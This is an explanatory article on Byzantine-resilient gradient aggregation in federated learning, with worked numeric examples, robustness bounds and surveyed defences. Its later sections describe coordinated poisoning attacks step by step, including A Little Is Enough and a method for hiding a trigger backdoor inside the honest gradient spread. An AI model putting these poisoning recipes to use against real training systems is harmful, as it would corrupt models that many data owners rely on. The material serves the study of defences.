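# Coordinated attacks on Byzantine-resilient gradient aggregation in federated learning

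## What does the server see when some clients lie?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners keep to themselves. A phone company can improve a keyboard's word predictions without collecting what people type, and a group of hospitals can train a tumour classifier without pooling patient records. The owners, or clients, train on their own data and send only the results to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016).

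This arrangement keeps the data private, but the server has to rely on reports it cannot check. A client may send a false report because of a fault or on purpose, and several clients may agree on their false reports beforehand. Researchers have designed ways of combining reports that tolerate some false ones, but others have designed coordinated attacks that get past these methods. Many of these attacks rely on regular similarities among honest reports, which a liar can imitate.

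### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some clients and broadcasts the current model to them, which amounts to a long list of numbers, the parameters. Each client then trains the model on its own data. It computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's error changes fastest, and shifts the parameters the opposite way, once or many times. The client uploads an update: either the gradient itself or the total change in its parameters. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data:

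new model = old model + Σ (nₖ / n) · uₖ

Here uₖ is client k's update, nₖ is its number of training examples, and n is the total number of examples over the clients in the round. If clients send gradients, the server multiplies the average by a step size and subtracts it. Then the next round begins. For phones, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds as typical orders of magnitude. When the clients are organisations such as banks or hospitals, there are typically 2 to 100 of them.

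Averaging the parameters of two trained networks doesn't always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues tried it on pairs of small networks that recognise handwritten digits, training each network on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. In federated learning, clients always share a starting point because the server sends them all the same model. This also makes their updates comparable. Each update is a displacement from the same point, so a difference between two of them reflects different data, chance in the training, or a false report.

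### What the server cannot check

The server receives vectors from the clients, but it doesn't receive the examples used to compute them or observe the training. The count nₖ in the formula also describes a dataset that only the client can see.

If all the data were in one place, an engineer could compare records from different sources and throw out the bad ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) notes that federated learning rules out such comparisons. It lists some substitutes, such as testing whether adding a client's model improves the shared one, or asking clients for statistics about their data. Those statistics, however, come from the same clients whose honesty is in doubt. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) notes that verifying the work done on the client's side can also be difficult.

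*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a newer system that moves most of the computation to the server's side, inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a processor. That should help verify which program ran, but it doesn't obviously help verify that the data were genuine. Avent and colleagues suggested hardware attestation for the data as future work. For example, a phone could certify that it computed its update from pictures its own camera took.

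The server's other difficulty is that honest clients also send different gradients, because their data differ. One person's typing or one hospital's patients are not representative of the whole population. Such data are called heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). McMahan and colleagues treated this as a defining property of the federated learning problem and noted that a client's own error function may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the error over all the data.

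Much of the early theory, including *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), assumed that honest machines all draw data from one source, so that each honest update equals the true gradient plus random noise. A machine can halve that noise by using four times as many examples per step. When clients' data are heterogeneous, honest updates also disagree in a way that no number of examples removes, because different clients' data are best fit by different models. The honest spread, meaning how far honest updates lie from their mean, therefore includes both noise and real differences between clients. The server can't tell from a single vector whether its distance from the others comes from unusual data or from a lie.

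### Byzantine clients

A Byzantine client is one that may send the server anything, whether through fault or malice. The term comes from distributed computing, where *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) described unreliable computers as generals who must reach a common decision although some of them may be traitors. An honest client follows the protocol, however unusual its data. Blanchard and colleagues, however, mention biases in how the data are distributed among machines as one possible cause of Byzantine behaviour. Such biases are normal in federated learning, so a definition that counted them as faults would treat nearly every client as suspect.

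A Byzantine client can poison its data by relabelling its training examples and then training as instructed. It can also ignore its data and upload any vector it chooses, which is called model update poisoning. Model update poisoning is more powerful, and as Avent and colleagues observe, any defence against arbitrary updates also covers data poisoning, since poisoned data affects the server only through the client's update.

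Attackers also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse in general, by lowering its accuracy or keeping it from converging. A targeted attack, often called a backdoor attack, tries to produce particular errors while the model works normally on everything else. In an example from Avent and colleagues, an image classifier learns to label green cars as birds. Somebody who checks only its overall accuracy will probably notice nothing. Avent and colleagues also warn that some attacks are hard to classify as either type, such as one that spoils the model for all but a small group of clients.

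In a coordinated attack, several Byzantine clients choose their updates together. One attacker can control all of them by registering many false clients, which is called a Sybil attack. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a prominent form of collusion. The clients can also act in different rounds, with earlier participants passing on what they learned to later ones.

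### What the attackers know

Every client in a round receives the current model, so an attacker who controls even one client knows where that round's training starts. Researchers make different assumptions about what else the attacker knows, especially about the honest clients' updates.

At one extreme, the attacker knows every client's update. Blanchard and colleagues assumed this, and also that the attacker knows the aggregation rule (the function the server uses to combine the updates) and that the Byzantine machines can cooperate freely. *ProDiGy* (2025), which proposes a defence, makes the same assumptions and calls this the strongest adversarial model. The model is useful for testing a defence, since one that holds against this attacker should hold against weaker ones, but it is less useful for predicting how much damage a real attacker would do.

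An attacker may instead know some honest updates, or something about them. If the clients it controls hold real data, it can first train on that data, following the protocol, to see what honest updates look like before deciding what to send. How well these updates represent those of other clients depends on how typical the controlled clients are, so heterogeneous data hinders the attacker as well as the server.

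At the other extreme, the attacker sees no honest updates. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025), which studies clients that add random noise to what they send, distinguishes two attackers of this kind. The "local-knowledge" attacker doesn't know how many honest clients there are, while the "partial-knowledge" attacker knows the number but none of their uploads. Other authors use "partial knowledge" more loosely, for anything between nothing and everything, so two papers that report results for a partially informed attacker may have tested quite different attackers.

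### A small example

Five honest clients hold equal amounts of data and train a model with two parameters. Each sends a vector of two numbers, its proposed change to each parameter. This example illustrates the definitions but proves nothing about real systems, which can have far more parameters. Even a small network that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognise digits had 1,663,370.

| Client | Update | Distance from honest mean | Cosine similarity to honest mean |
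|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | (1.2, 2) | 2.01 | 0.51 |
| Honest 2 | (0.9, 1) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Honest 3 | (0.8, 0) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Honest 4 | (0.9, −1) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Honest 5 | (1.2, −2) | 2.01 | 0.51 |

The mean of the five vectors is (1, 0). Each vector would raise the first parameter by about 1, but their changes to the second parameter differ and cancel out.

The covariance matrix describes this spread. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one coordinate, which is the average of the clients' squared deviations from the mean. The variance is 0.028 for the first coordinate and 2 for the second, so the honest variance is about seventy times larger in the second coordinate. The off-diagonal entry is the average product of each client's two deviations. It would be positive if clients with a high first coordinate also tended to have a high second one. Here the products are 0.4, −0.1,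 0, 0.1 and −0.4, which add up to zero, so the matrix is diagonal.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products, divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

With these tools it's possible to say what "correlation" means in this field, where the word covers three different things:

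- **Correlation between clients** is resemblance between the updates that different clients send in the same round. Honest clients 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Honest clients 1 and 5 have one of −0.47, so two clients can both follow the protocol and still pull partly against each other.
- **Correlation between coordinates** is a relation between the numbers inside an update, so that one of them helps to predict another. Covariance picks up only straight-line relations. In the example it is zero, and yet the first coordinate always equals 0.8 plus a tenth of the square of the second. An attacker or a defender who looks only at the covariance matrix will miss that curve.
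- **Correlation between rounds** is resemblance between updates sent at different times. A client whose data hardly change may ask for much the same thing several rounds running. The example has only one round and so can't show this. In large phone systems the server may not be able to use it either, because a given phone will probably take part only once; hospitals and banks come back every round.

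Now add two Byzantine clients who know the five honest updates, and let the server take the plain mean of all seven vectors.

Suppose first that both liars send (−10, 0). The mean moves from (1, 0) to (−2.14, 0), so the model goes backwards about twice as fast as it should have gone forwards. One liar would be enough to reverse it. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine machine can make any fixed weighted sum equal any vector it chooses, provided that its own weight isn't zero. The liar works out what the others contribute, subtracts it from the total it wants, and sends the remainder divided by its own weight. With five honest clients and one liar, a mean of (−1, 0) requires a total of (−6, 0). The honest clients contribute (5, 0), so the liar sends (−11, 0). *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) also notes that one Byzantine failure can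 completely skew the average. Robust aggregation rules were designed for this reason, to stay near the honest mean despite Byzantine clients.

But almost any check would catch the lie (−10, 0). It is 11 units from the honest mean, while no honest client is much more than 2 units away, and it points in exactly the opposite direction.

If both instead send (1, −2), each coordinate lies within the range that honest clients produced. The distance from the honest mean is 2.00, slightly less than for honest clients 1 and 5. The cosine similarity to the mean is 0.45, a little below the lowest honest value of 0.51, and the similarity to honest client 5 is above 0.99. Avent and colleagues warn more generally that Byzantine clients who can see the model or the honest updates may give their own updates a similar size and variance to the honest ones, which makes them hard to detect.

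The mean of the seven vectors is now (1, −0.57). The first parameter moves as it should, so anyone watching it sees normal progress. The second parameter, which should have stayed put, drifts by more than half a unit in one round. Dropping the suspicious vectors doesn't obviously help, because a server that drops all three vectors near (1, −2) also loses the one from honest client 5. The mean of the remaining four is (0.95, 0.5), almost as far off in the other direction.

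## How do robust aggregation rules work, and what do they guarantee?

Robust aggregation rules limit how far a few false updates can shift the result. They all assume that most clients are honest. If half the clients were Byzantine, they could send a mirror image of the honest updates, and the server would have no way to tell which half was honest.

Let n be the number of clients in a round and f the number of Byzantine clients. In the small example, n = 7 and f = 2, and a good rule should return a value close to the honest mean, (1, 0).

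### One coordinate at a time

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the n values that clients propose for a parameter and takes the middle one:

output for parameter j = median(x₁ⱼ, x₂ⱼ, …, xₙⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is the j-th number in client i's update. If fewer than half the clients are malicious (f < n/2), at least one honest value lies at or below the median and at least one lies at or above it. Malicious clients can therefore move the median only within the range of honest values.

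The trimmed mean drops the f̂ largest and f̂ smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest:

output for parameter j = (sum of the remaining values) / (n − 2f̂)

Here f̂ is the number of Byzantine clients the server allows for, which may differ from the true number, f. If f̂ is at least f, any Byzantine value that survives the trimming falls between honest values. This rule, too, can tolerate any f below n/2. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed both rules for machines that draw their data independently from the same distribution.

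In the crude attack, both malicious clients send (−10, 0). The sorted values for the first parameter are −10, −10, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.2, so the median is 0.9. The median for the second parameter is 0, so the median rule outputs (0.9, 0). The trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 outputs (0.87, 0), whereas the plain mean gave (−2.14, 0).

No client sent (0.9, 0). A rule that aggregates each coordinate separately can output a vector that violates the relations between coordinates, such as the curve that every honest update here lies on.

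### Whole vectors at once

The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

output = the z that minimises ‖z − x₁‖ + ‖z − x₂‖ + … + ‖z − xₙ‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Each update acts as if it pulls on z with the same force at any distance, so liars gain nothing by moving further away. Against (−10, 0), the result is about (0.66, 0). In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, the server first averages clients in groups and then takes the geometric median of the group averages. The method tolerates f liars as long as 2(1 + ε)f ≤ n, where ε is any small positive constant, so just under half of the clients can be liars.

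Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, selects one client's update and discards all the others. Each update gets a score:

score of xᵢ = sum of squared distances from xᵢ to its n − f − 2 nearest other updates

The rule selects the update with the lowest score. An honest update should have many honest neighbours close to it. If a small group of malicious updates lies far from the honest ones, the nearest neighbours of each malicious update will include some distant honest updates, which raises its score. The proof requires 2f + 2 < n, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of malicious ones, so at most two of seven clients can be malicious.

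In the example, Krum scores each client by summing the three smallest squared distances from its update to the others. Honest clients 2 and 4 score 6.10, honest client 3 scores 6.18, and honest clients 1 and 5 score 14.34. The malicious clients at (−10, 0) score about 236. Clients 2 and 4 tie for the lowest score, so Krum outputs either (0.9, 1) or (0.9, −1). This rejects the malicious updates, but the output is still about 1 unit from the honest mean because a single client's update is a poor estimate of the mean of all five.

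Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores instead. With m = n − f = 5, it averages exactly the five honest clients' updates and recovers (1, 0).

Papers differ on how many neighbours to count. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, use the n − f nearest updates including the update itself, which is one more neighbour than in the original Krum. They describe the two versions as the same object, but in this example the extra neighbour changes Krum's selection to honest client 3. Multi-Krum selects the same five clients under both versions.

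### Bulyan

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, pointed out a weakness of distance-based rules that is hard to see with vectors of only two numbers. Squared distances add up over coordinates, so in a network with d parameters the typical distance between honest updates grows roughly like √d. A rule that checks only distance must accept deviations of that size, and an attacker can put the whole deviation into one parameter.

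Bulyan extends Krum with a check on every coordinate. The server runs Krum, sets aside the update it selects, and repeats this on the rest until it has selected n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. This step excludes malicious values that are extreme in a single coordinate, which reduces the attacker's leeway to the order of 1/√d.

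Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients to tolerate f dishonest ones, so with seven clients it can tolerate only one. In the running example, two of the seven are dishonest. Bulyan would select three updates, but the number it must then average comes out to −1, so it has no output.

### Why a modest lie does more damage

In the next case, both liars send (1, −2), which is within the honest range in each coordinate. The table gives each rule's output and its distance from the honest mean.

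| Rule | Output against (−10, 0) | Error | Output against (1, −2) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (−2.14, 0) | 3.14 | (1, −0.57) | 0.57 |
| Median | (0.9, 0) | 0.10 | (1, −1) | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, f̂ = 2 | (0.87, 0) | 0.13 | (0.97, −1) | 1.00 |
| Geometric median | (0.66, 0) | 0.34 | (0.9, −1) | 1.00 |
| Krum | (0.9, 1) or (0.9, −1) | 1.00 | (1, −2) | 2.00 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | (1, 0) | 0 | (0.98, −1.4) | 1.40 |

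Every robust rule now does worse than the plain mean. The mean gives each of the seven clients equal weight, so two malicious clients reporting values 2 units below the honest mean shift the result by 2 × 2/7 ≈ 0.57. To shift it by a whole unit, they would have to report values 3.5 units below the honest mean, which is outside the honest range.

The median is the middle value in sorted order, however far away the other values are. For the second parameter, the median of the five honest values is 0. Adding two malicious values of −2 moves it to −1. The trimmed mean removes two of the three values at −2 and the two highest values, 1 and 2, which are both honest and would have offset the malicious ones. It then averages −2, −1 and 0.

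Krum fails for a different reason. The two attackers send identical vectors, and honest client 5's vector is only 0.2 away. The attackers' score of 1.05 is lower than honest client 5's 1.17 and honest client 4's 3.03, so Krum outputs the attackers' vector. Colluders can lower their scores by sending nearly identical vectors. (With the extra neighbour that Bareilles and colleagues count, honest client 4 would narrowly win, with an error of about 1.) Multi-Krum keeps both attackers and drops honest clients 1 and 2.

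The small number of clients exaggerates this effect but doesn't create it. If there were very many honest clients, their second coordinates followed a normal distribution with the same variance, and two-sevenths of all clients sent −2, the median would drift by about 0.74 and the mean still by 0.57. The median does better than the mean against more extreme false values, which it is designed to resist.

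### The robustness coefficient

None of these rules has broken its guarantee. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a measure that now serves as a common standard for such guarantees. A rule F has robustness coefficient κ if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − mean of S‖² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of the vectors in S from their mean)

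S stands for the honest clients. The inequality has to hold for every possible S because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. The right-hand side scales with the spread among honest clients, so the definition allows more error when they disagree more.

In the example, the average squared spread of the honest gradients is 0.028 + 2 = 2.028. Against the attack vector (1, −2), the median's squared error is 0.49 times this spread and Krum's is 1.97 times, both far below the proven upper bounds.

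| Rule | Proven upper bound on κ | For n = 7, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, geometric median | 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))² | 11.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 6.7 |
| Krum | (√2 + 1)²(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 9.7 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | ((n − f)/(n − 2f)) × (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))² | 7.1 |

The plain mean has no finite κ, because a single malicious client can make its error arbitrarily large. A finite κ rules out unbounded error, but it doesn't guarantee that a rule will beat the plain mean against a particular attack. The plain mean's ratio here is only 0.16.

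The definition also sums the spread over all coordinates, so κ doesn't capture the direction in which honest clients disagree, which a careful attacker exploits. In the example, the trimmed mean's bound of 6.7 permits a squared error of about 13.5, and the inequality allows all of it to fall on the first parameter, where the honest variance is 0.028.

No rule can make κ arbitrarily small. Suppose five clients send the number 0 and two send 1. If the two ones are lies, the honest clients agree exactly, the spread is zero, and the rule has to output 0. But the same seven numbers could come from a round in which both ones are honest and two of the zeros are lies. The honest mean would then be 0.4, the average squared spread 0.24, and the squared error 0.16, which is two-thirds of the spread. With f ones and n − f zeros, the same argument gives

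κ ≥ f / (n − 2f)

With seven clients, the bound is 0.2 if one is Byzantine, 0.67 if two are, and 3 if three are. It goes to infinity as the Byzantine share of clients approaches half.

Allouah and colleagues found that the trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of this bound as long as f is not close to n/2. Their bounds on κ for the median, the geometric median and Krum don't fall below a constant even when very few clients are Byzantine, because these rules discard information even when every client is honest. To fix this, they replace each update with the average of its nearest neighbours before applying the rule.

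Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but it was not proved to have a finite κ until 2026, by Bareilles and colleagues. They define κ as the smallest constant for which the robustness guarantee holds, so each rule has exactly one value, and they derive lower and upper bounds on it. For 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, the bounds are 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with m = 90. These ranges support the practitioners' preference but do not prove it, because they overlap. When Byzantine clients are rare, averaging lowers the upper bound only once m exceeds about 17% of the clients. The exact κ of the median, trimmed mean and geometric median remains unknown.

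### What the guarantee means for training

An error in one round matters less than where training ends up. Allouah and colleagues studied gradient descent in which every honest client sends its exact gradient and the server applies a rule with coefficient κ. After T rounds, the algorithm outputs a model at which

‖honest mean gradient‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(E₀ − E*)/T

G² is an upper limit on the average squared honest spread at every model. L limits how quickly the gradients change as the model changes, E₀ is the honest clients' average error at the start, and E* is the lowest possible value of that error. Training is finished when the honest mean gradient is zero.

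The last term shrinks with more rounds, but 4κG² doesn't. If all honest clients have the same data and compute exact gradients, G is zero and so is this term. If their data differ, training stalls some distance from where it would have ended with only honest clients. When clients compute gradients on random samples of their data and smooth them over time, a similar bound holds on average. The error from sampling noise shrinks with more rounds, but a term proportional to κG² remains.

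A better rule can lower this floor, but only to the order of (f/n)G², a lower bound that Allouah and colleagues cite for any algorithm. Rules whose κ is of order f/n reach this bound. Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, also established lower bounds for heterogeneous data and designed methods that match them up to logarithmic factors. The floor is thus a property of the problem and reflects the ambiguity in the example of zeros and ones, where the same reports fit two different sets of honest clients.

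The floor can be high in practice. Allouah and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, and extremely heterogeneous data. Without attackers, it reached 98% accuracy. They tried five attacks on each rule, and the worst one reduced accuracy to 58% for the geometric median, 27% for the trimmed mean, 19% for the median and 10% for Krum, the same as random guessing among ten digits. All four rules had a proven finite κ, and the proportion of Byzantine clients was well below half.

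One reason may be that the theory's model of heterogeneous data assumes a single limit G² on the spread of honest clients' gradients at every model, which even simple problems violate. Suppose that each client fits a line through the origin, with slope θ, to one point (a, b). Its error is ½(θa − b)², and its gradient is a(θa − b). If two clients' values of a differ in magnitude, their gradients move apart without limit as θ grows, so no fixed G² can bound the spread.

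*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) therefore lets the limit grow with the honest mean gradient g:

average squared honest spread ≤ G² + B²‖g‖²

This change lowers the breakdown point, the share of Byzantine clients at which a rule can no longer bound its error, from the usual 1/2 to 1/(2 + B²). A rough calculation shows why. If G is zero, a rule's squared error can reach κB²‖g‖², so once κB² exceeds 1, the error can be larger than the gradient and reverse the step. The smallest possible κ is f/(n − 2f), which keeps κB² below 1 only if f/n is below 1/(2 + B²).

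With B = 1, a third of the clients can block progress. In the running example, the squared honest spread is 2.03 and the squared length of the honest mean is 1. If that ratio held throughout training and G were zero, the breakdown point would be just under 25%. Two liars among seven clients make up 29%, so no rule could guarantee progress, even though five of the seven are honest.

### The price when nobody attacks

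A server usually doesn't know whether anyone is attacking. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) analyses the error that robust rules make when every client is honest.

A rule that tolerates liars must make some error even when every client is honest. Suppose seven clients are all honest. Five send 0, and two with unusual data send 1. The true mean is 2/7, but a rule that tolerates two liars must output 0, because the clients sending 1 might be lying. Its squared error is 0.4 times the average squared spread. In general, this ratio is at least f̂/(n − f̂) in the worst case, and the trimmed mean attains this bound. For seven clients, the worst-case ratio is 0.75 for the median and 1 for the geometric median. The error disadvantages clients with unusual data, who in this example lose all influence on the model.

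Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extended the analysis to servers that misjudge the number of attackers. If the server allows for f̂ liars and the true number f is no greater, then κ is at least

f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

and a suitable rule comes within a constant factor of this. The bound rises with f̂, so every unnecessary allowance costs something. If f̂ is too low, there may be no bound at all. A trimmed mean that removes three values from each end can't remove four huge lies, and the one that remains can drag the average anywhere. Chen and colleagues constructed training problems in which such an underestimate makes the model diverge from any starting point.

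They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 16 clients and a trimmed mean. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

| f̂ | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
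| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Allowing for seven attackers who didn't exist lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points when clients had similar data and by 22 when their data were very different. Underestimating the number of attackers by even one was disastrous in both cases. An operator who is unsure of the number should therefore guess high, but this lowers accuracy most when clients' data differ, which is where federated learning is most useful.

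The attackers in this experiment uploaded random numbers, so the right-hand columns show what happens when a rule removes too few obviously false values. The experiment didn't test a trimmed mean with the correct f̂ against coordinated attackers.

The median and geometric median do not use the estimate f̂. Neither does centred clipping, which shortens any update that lies too far from a reference vector. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, call such defences "uninformed" and warn that many still rely on hidden assumptions about the attack. For instance, a check on the length of updates relies on attackers changing the length. Such a check could miss the lie (1, −2), whose length of 2.24 is close to the 2.33 of the vectors that honest clients 1 and 5 send.

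### Learning the weights

The rules so far either give the accepted clients equal weight or, like Krum, rely on one of them. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, argue that equal weights are a mistake when data are heterogeneous. If a server removes some clients, the rest may hold too few examples of certain classes, and equal weights do nothing to correct that. Their method, FedLAW, treats the weights as quantities to learn together with the model. It looks for a model θ and weights w that minimise

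w₁E₁(θ) + w₂E₂(θ) + … + wₙEₙ(θ)

where Eᵢ is client i's error on its own data. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. No weight may exceed a cap t, and at most s of them may differ from zero. If s = n − f and t = 1/(n − f), the only option left is to exclude f clients and weight the others equally. A looser cap gives the method room to choose.

Each round takes two exchanges:

1. The server sends out the current model, and clients return their gradients.
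2. The server takes a trial step using the current weights and sends out the resulting model. Clients return their errors and gradients at this new point.
3. The server raises the weight of a client whose original gradient points the same way as the weighted gradient at the trial model. It lowers the weight of a client that reports a large error.
4. The server keeps the s largest weights, sets the rest to zero, and adjusts the result to satisfy the cap and the sum. It then takes the real step with the new weights.

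Parsa and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the extra exchange, but report that the model learns faster per exchange, which offsets much of the added communication. They intend the method for a moderate number of long-lived clients that take part in every round.

The main resilience theorem assumes 2f + 2 ≤ n, smooth error functions and limited differences between honest clients. It also assumes that no Byzantine gradient is longer than the longest honest one, a condition the server can approximate by shortening long vectors. The server still needs to know roughly how many attackers there are to choose s. A separate theorem covers attackers who lie about their errors.

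The guarantee is weak for large groups of clients because its bound on the average error grows with the square root of the number of attackers as well as with their share. For 80 attackers among 200 clients, the bound is more than 30 times H, the paper's measure of how far the honest clients' expected gradients lie from their mean. The theorem limits the angle of the aggregated step only if this bound is smaller than the true gradient, so in this case the honest clients' expected gradients would have to be nearly identical.

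The experimental results are better than the theorem would suggest. Parsa and colleagues tested five attacks on 200 clients, of which 10% to 40% were malicious. On strongly heterogeneous handwritten-digit data, with 40% of clients reversing their gradients, FedLAW's accuracy was 3.6% higher than the next-best defence's. On CIFAR-10, with 40% of clients flipping their labels, it reached 70.5%, compared with 62.2% for Bulyan, the next best. Bulyan is designed for at most 49 attackers among 200 clients, however, and this test had 80. With reversed gradients and more heterogeneous data, FedLAW led by 59.4% to 56.2%. The weights typically settled within 20 rounds.

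The third step detects attackers whose gradients point away from everyone else's, as they tend to with label flipping and reversed gradients, but the lie (1, −2) doesn't point away. If the running example starts with equal weights, gradients hardly change between the two models, and all clients report the same error, the weighted update is (1, −0.57). Honest client 5 agrees with it best, followed by the two liars and honest clients 4 and 3. With s = 5, FedLAW would drop honest clients 1 and 2, as Multi-Krum did. A Little Is Enough, one of the five attacks that Parsa and colleagues tested, also keeps its gradients within the honest spread, and FedLAW performed only about as well against it as the strongest older rules.

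## How can attackers hide inside the normal spread of honest gradients?

The lie (1, −2) works in the running example because honest clients already disagree about the second parameter. Their updates have a standard deviation of 1.41 along that axis, so a shift of 2 is only about 1.4 standard deviations, and two of the five honest clients are just as far out. Along the first axis, the standard deviation is 0.17, so the same shift would be about 12 standard deviations, while no honest client is more than 1.2 standard deviations from the mean.

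An attacker has more room to hide in directions where honest gradients vary more. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) describes how, in general, false updates are harder to detect when honest updates vary more. This suggests that clients can leave attackers less room by using momentum, which smooths each client's gradients over several rounds and so reduces the variation among honest clients.

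Many coordinated attacks follow one formula:

false update = honest mean + γ × p

The vector p sets the direction of the perturbation, and the number γ sets its size. Usually all the Byzantine clients send the same vector. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) puts two of the best-known attacks, A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation, into this form. The later Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks also fit it.

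### A small shift in every coordinate

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, shift every coordinate by the same small number of honest standard deviations. The attack takes four steps:

1. The Byzantine clients train honestly on their own data and pool the results. From these they estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of honest updates in each coordinate.
2. They work out how many honest clients they need on their side to form a majority: s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f, where the brackets mean rounding down.
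3. Assuming that honest values follow a normal distribution, they look up how many standard deviations, z, they can move while s honest clients probably lie even further out.
4. They all send μ − zσ, or all send μ + zσ, in every coordinate.

In Baruch and colleagues' worked example, 24 of 50 clients are Byzantine, so the attackers need two honest clients to reach a majority of 26. They set z = 1.75, the point below which 48/50 of a normal distribution lies. If two honest values lie beyond that point, the false value becomes the median.

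This calculation is a little optimistic. Only 26 of the clients are honest, and on average just one of them falls beyond 1.75σ. Özfatura and colleagues revise the formula to count only honest clients, which lowers z to about 1.43. In the running example, where two of seven clients are Byzantine, the original formula gives z = 0.57 and the revised one gives 0.25.

With z = 0.57, the two Byzantine clients both send (0.91, −0.80). Honest clients 4 and 5 have second coordinates of −1 and −2, so they are the two "supporters" the attackers need, and −0.80 becomes the median. The same happens in the first coordinate. The median rule and Krum both return exactly the false vector, while the plain mean moves by only 0.23.

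Coordination matters here because the attackers are trying to occupy the middle of the sorted list. A single client at μ − zσ is one value among many, but 24 clients at that point can occupy the middle with only two other clients beyond them. For the attack on Krum, Baruch and colleagues point out that only one client has to send the false vector, because Krum selects only one vector.

The attackers don't need to know the honest clients' updates or the aggregation rule, and Baruch and colleagues used the same false vector against every defence. But the attackers' own data must be representative. *SoK* (2025), a survey that benchmarks attacks and defences, lists the underlying assumption that clients' parameters are independent, identically distributed and normal. Later papers often give the attacker the true honest mean and standard deviation instead, which makes the attack stronger than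 the original.

Baruch and colleagues first tested whether such small shifts do any harm by shifting every client's parameters by z standard deviations, with no defence in place, and recording the model's best accuracy.

| Shift z | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1 | 59.6 |
| 0.5 | 89.0 | 28.4 |
| 1 | 82.4 | 20.9 |
| 1.5 | 77.8 | 17.5 |

The attack does far more damage on the harder task. Baruch and colleagues attribute this to clients' gradients varying more on a hard task, which makes each standard deviation a larger distance.

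They then ran the attack on CIFAR-10, with about 20% of 51 clients Byzantine and z = 1. Accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under a trimmed mean, compared with 28% under plain averaging. These falls must be relative, since accuracy started at 59.6%. Krum lost a third of its accuracy with only 5% of clients Byzantine.

Averaging does best because it dilutes small shifts, as in the running example. In the digit experiment, 24% of clients shifted their gradients by 1.5σ, which moves the average by only 0.36σ. Baruch and colleagues suggest that attackers could have one client send a very large false gradient, in case the server uses plain averaging, while the rest send gradients with the small shift.

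Attackers can also hide a backdoor within the normal spread of honest gradients. They train a model to give their chosen answer whenever a bright square appears in the corner of an image. As they train, they penalise each parameter for moving away from the honest mean, measured in standard deviations, and afterwards they clip whatever still lies outside the permitted range. With a range of only 0.2 standard deviations and 24% of clients Byzantine, the CIFAR-10 model gave the attackers' answer on 81% of marked images under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, compared with 7% under plain averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4 to 8 percentage points under the three robust rules, which an operator training a new model might not notice. But in another run, on images of digits, with a wider range and more weight on the backdoor, the backdoor worked every time under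 plain averaging.

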